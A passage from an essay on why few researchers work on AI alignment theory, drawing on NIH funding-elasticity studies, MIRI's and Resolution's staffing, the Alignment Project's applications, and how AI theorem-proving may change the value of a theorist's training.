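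Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each call for proposals with each scientist's earlier papers, scoring two texts as more similar if they often used the same rare terms. He then looked at who applied. If a scientist ignored a generous call on an unfamiliar subject but answered a smaller one close to her own work, Myers could estimate how much money she would have needed to change subjects. His model also accounted for the number of competitors she could expect.

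Kyle Myers found that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of an earlier version of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small".

An example in Myers's online appendix illustrates how small a one-standard-deviation change of topic is. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), also in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation less similar, which is about average for an NIH application. The virologist would want four times the funding to choose the SIV project over the dengue project.

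Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a larger change, of about 30 per cent, would cost roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity mattered far more than money in the decision to apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

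The grants changed what the winners studied. Myers compared the winners with scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had worse chances because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

A move from algebraic geometry to the tiling problem is much longer than a move from one monkey vaccine to another, so these figures look discouraging. There are several reasons why they probably exaggerate the price of a theorist:

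- A biologist who changes direction may need new equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000. A mathematician needs very little.
- An NIH grant mainly pays for the research. The scientist's own income may hardly change, whereas a job at Resolution could double or triple a mathematician's salary.
- NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps, which tend to be subjects that scientists like less than average. He notes that requests from Congress may push the estimate the other way.
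- Students have no established subject to leave.

The scientists in the study, however, kept their jobs and stayed in their disciplines, whereas a mathematician who joins a new nonprofit may have to give up a post she could not easily get back.

Newer research suggests that the design of a funding scheme also affects which subjects scientists work on. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared the publications of scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners moved towards the subject of their grants. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency for advanced energy technology that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for general calls.

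Scientists also have a professional reason to stay in their field. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have. This penalty held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and it is growing. Myers thought it odd that almost no major agency pays scientists simply to change subject. Paying a logician a year's salary to learn about alignment, with no paper due at the end, would be a cheap way to find out how much of the obstacle is the difficulty of changing fields.

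### Other explanations

There are three other common explanations: capable people may be rare, they may expect the work to fail, or they may never have heard of it or found anyone to teach them. Each explanation fits the low headcount as well as poor incentives do, but each implies something different about what would change it.

| Explanation | Effect of higher pay alone | What would help more |
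|---|---|---|
| Poor incentives | More good theorists | Posts and longer grants as well as pay |
| Too few people with the ability | More applicants, but few good ones | Recruiting from harder subjects, or years of training |
| Doubts about the work | Few serious newcomers | A striking result, or more time before superintelligence |
| Ignorance or lack of mentors | Little, until word spreads | Publicity and teaching |

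John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that ability limits the number of theorists. He thinks that making any progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", and that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not provide as much general skill. The degree itself doesn't matter to him, but he has tried training people without that background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

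He blames the way the field recruits. He believes that for several years most newcomers came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their members were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would rather recruit physicists, who in his experience see how to approach the hard problems as soon as they understand them. He would like them to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

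Wentworth's evidence is his own impression of the people he has met, including those at the ILIAD conference, who had already chosen the subject and may be unusually suited to it. If he is right, though, ability cannot be the whole explanation. There are thousands of physics postdocs, they are not highly paid, and hardly any work on alignment theory. Something else must be keeping them away, whether pay, ignorance of the field or a preference for physics.

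Doubts about the work are easier to document, because people with influence have acted on them. MIRI closed its team because of them, and Gillen has some of the same doubts about his own team's research at Resolution. Resolution, which launched as Sequent, noted in its announcement that no existing alignment theory nonprofit had yet affected how companies train frontier models. A mathematician who reads that may reasonably conclude that her work would be ignored too. Her interest term in the model would then be small, and only a very high salary would make up for it. Doubts can also apply to only some of the research, so someone who agrees with MIRI about tiling may still have hopes for singular learning theory.

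Geoffrey Irving of Resolution is more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that the field is at most 20 to 25 years old and for most of that time did very little work, on only a couple of approaches. If few good mathematicians have considered the problem, most have never made the comparison in the model, and we can't infer anything about the pay from their absence. Richard Möhn did make the comparison and accepted the low pay for four years, but he had no mentor.

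The proposed causes also reinforce one another. A subject with few posts has few senior people, so newcomers cannot find mentors and fewer of them become good. With fewer good people there are fewer results, and doubts about the work grow. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the shortage each cause explains. Money spent on posts might eventually ease all of them, but if the shortage of mentors is severe, this would take much longer than a simple supply elasticity suggests.

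### Three recent changes as rough tests

#### The end of MIRI's posts

The salaries of MIRI's ten agent foundations theorists ended in mid-2024. If pay alone decided who worked on the subject, all ten would have left then, but Demski continued. He, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat now have salaries at Resolution, so at least three of the ten were in the subject two years later. Interest alone would have kept all ten in it, and some of the other seven may be working on it independently.

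Even a full record of what the ten did would be hard to interpret. They lost their salaries just as they learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had given up hope in their kind of research, so anyone who left could have done so for either reason. They had also spent years on the subject, and newcomers are unlikely to be as attached to it.

#### Applications to the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications, which is strong evidence that many academics will at least propose alignment research when somebody offers to pay for it. This response counts against the idea that researchers outside the field have never heard of the problem. It also fits the NIH results, since a professor who wins a grant can keep her post and choose a project close to her earlier work, as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris did.

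It is harder to tell whether the applicants were any good. UK AISI scored every proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted at most one in eight. Such a low rate might fit the ability explanation, but some of the rejected proposals may have been good science with little relevance to alignment, and the organisers could review only a limited number of full applications.

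The response also had causes besides the money on offer. Interest in AI safety was already rising, and some applicants may have relabeled existing projects. Other careers were also getting worse. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found that barely half of the young US scientists surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. In the model's terms, the best alternative had lost value, so more people would consider alignment even if alignment itself had become no more attractive.

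Scientists do change subject when their funding is in danger. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had more trouble getting grants as relations between the countries worsened, and tended to move to new topics. Those who moved received slightly more total funding. If such applicants made up much of the 800, some would go back to their old subjects once the money returned.

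#### Hiring at Resolution

Resolution is the best test of whether higher pay attracts more theorists, because its lowest research salary is more than twice a typical grant. At least three of the five people on its agent foundations team had already worked on the subject for years. This would be likely in the first months however much pay affects the supply of researchers, since a new employer with high salaries can most easily hire the people it already knows.

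The size of the team is weak evidence about supply, because five posts could be filled whether supply responds weakly or strongly to pay. Stephen McAleese counted eight people in agent foundations. If pay rose from $100,000 to $236,000, or by 136 per cent, the number willing to do the work would rise to about 10 at an elasticity of 0.2 and about 30 at an elasticity of 2, by the same arithmetic as before.

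It would be more useful to know how many qualified applicants Resolution turned away and how many came from outside alignment, but neither figure appears to be public. Resolution also isn't hiring people who need much mentoring, so its hiring is not yet evidence of whether good salaries would attract students.

### Agent foundations or better-defined theory

The new money has so far gone mostly to theory with clearer problems, both at Resolution and through the Alignment Project. The NIH study suggests that this would happen even if funders had no preference. Outsiders choose the topics closest to what they know. A complexity theorist can recognise a problem about debate between AI systems as complexity theory, but very few people come from a field that resembles tiling.

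Researchers can also hand a well-defined problem to another group. Sequent gave the example of research on heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain a neural network's behaviour without a full proof. This research has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists with no interest in AI might be able to settle. Researchers can't hand over the tiling problem in this way while they are still arguing about what it means for an agent to trust its successor.

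Irving has another reason to prefer problems that need little new theory. He told 80,000 Hours that shallower mathematics would make fast progress more likely. A good definition of how an AI system combines speed with rules of thumb might come within six months or a year. If alignment requires decades of deep theory, he expects that theory to come too late. Agent foundations can still qualify, since its mathematics is often simple, but this reasoning favours the parts that could soon be useful.

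Resolution's theorists may also face pressure from within. At its launch, the organisation said that safety research at the labs had collapsed into too few approaches and that urgent work on present systems tends to draw people in. It worried that the same would happen to its own staff, and hopes that a culture of many separate bets will prevent this.

A funder who wanted more people in agent foundations would probably have to issue a call that names the field. The energy research suggests that a programme designed to attract newcomers moves scientists further from their existing research than a general call does. The NIH has used targeted calls for a similar purpose. Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, who listed opening up relatively neglected fields among his reasons for issuing them. A call for agent foundations would still need reviewers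 who could recognise a good proposal, and most of those reviewers would be potential applicants.

### AI that proves theorems

AI systems now prove research-level theorems, which changes the value of a theorist's training. When Resolution launched in June 2026, it cited AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a proof is either correct or not, and AI systems improve fastest at tasks with checkable answers.

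*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), an economic model of the market for research assistants who have not yet started a doctorate, separates two effects. An assistant's contribution is

productivity on the remaining tasks × (1 − share of tasks that AI does)

AI displaces a junior theorist by doing a larger share of her tasks, and augments her by making her more productive at the rest. Suppose that proving, calculating and checking make up 70 per cent of her work, and that AI takes over all three. Her contribution then rises only if she becomes more than 3.3 times as productive at the remaining 30 per cent (1 ÷ 0.3). In the model, one more research result may also be worth less to her employer if AI makes results plentiful.

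#### The case that theory careers become more valuable

A 3.3-fold gain is not absurd for someone whose remaining work is choosing definitions. A theorist may now spend months proving things about a definition before she finds out it is a bad one. If AI can work out a definition's consequences and look for counterexamples in a day, she can try many more definitions. Irving described this to 80,000 Hours as a chance to "play in definition space" while machines do the lower-level work.

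Agent foundations could benefit more than other theory, because definitions are a larger part of the work. Demski's paper on when an agent has reason to modify itself had proofs that some mathematicians would find easy. AI would have helped him relatively little with the hard part, whereas it might have done most of the work on a well-posed conjecture in complexity theory.

Faster results would also help theorists get through short review periods. In the earlier example, 27 per cent of theory projects produced a result within eighteen months. If AI doubled the chance of a result in each six-month period to 20 per cent, that share would rise to 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). AI would also give an independent researcher a technical collaborator, but it could not write her a reference that an employer would trust.

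#### The case that they become less valuable

Proofs have been the most reliable credential in the field because a hard theorem shows outsiders that its author is capable. A committee learns much less about a theorist from a theorem that AI may have proved. She would then have to persuade people that her definitions are good, which they have always found hardest to judge.

Junior researchers may lose a way to learn as well as a way to prove themselves. Sequent observed that people acquire the judgement to choose definitions and experiments through long experience and intensive mentorship. Proving lemmas for senior researchers has been part of that experience, and it gave senior researchers a reason to mentor them. If AI proves the lemmas, busy mentors need students less. Judgement might then be better paid while fewer people develop it.

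AI may also learn to choose definitions. In June, Resolution thought that machines did not yet have as much of this judgement as the best human researchers, but AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since then. The founders accept that a machine with general human-level intelligence could, by definition, acquire it, and they intend to collect data that might help. Irving expects skills that are hard to check, such as intuition and planning, to lag behind mathematics by less than several years. If so, a student who starts developing a taste for definitions now may acquire it just as it stops being scarce.

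People with good judgement could remain valuable as a check on AI even then. Irving worries that errors in alignment research may be invisible until someone has built a superintelligent system. A lab that makes a mistake in capabilities research gets a weak model, notices, and tries again, but it may not get another attempt if a mistaken theory of alignment persuades it that a dangerous model is safe. Someone would have to decide whether an AI system's definitions captured the danger, at least while people had reasons not to leave that decision to the system.

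#### Whether a long training is worth starting

Short time horizons make the problem worse for students. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all of a theorist's work in 3 years, a 30 per cent chance that it will take 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it will take 20. These probabilities are invented, but they roughly follow Irving, who thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years and hopes it will take 10 or 20.

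Someone who starts research immediately can expect 8.5 years of useful work (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20), compared with 4.5 years (0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 15) for someone who first trains for five years. The training is worthwhile only if it raises their productivity by at least about 89 per cent. In an ordinary 40-year career, a 14 per cent gain would be enough.

The same arithmetic is much more favorable to people who are changing subject. A complexity theorist who needs one year to learn about alignment can expect 7.5 useful years. Short horizons therefore support Resolution's decision to hire experienced people from other fields, and they make a subject with few mentors even less attractive to a 22-year-old. They can also drive away people who already have the training. Irving thinks many safety researchers at the labs should move to governments, where he believes one more person would make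 a bigger difference. A theorist who shares his forecast might decide to move too, even if Resolution paid her well.
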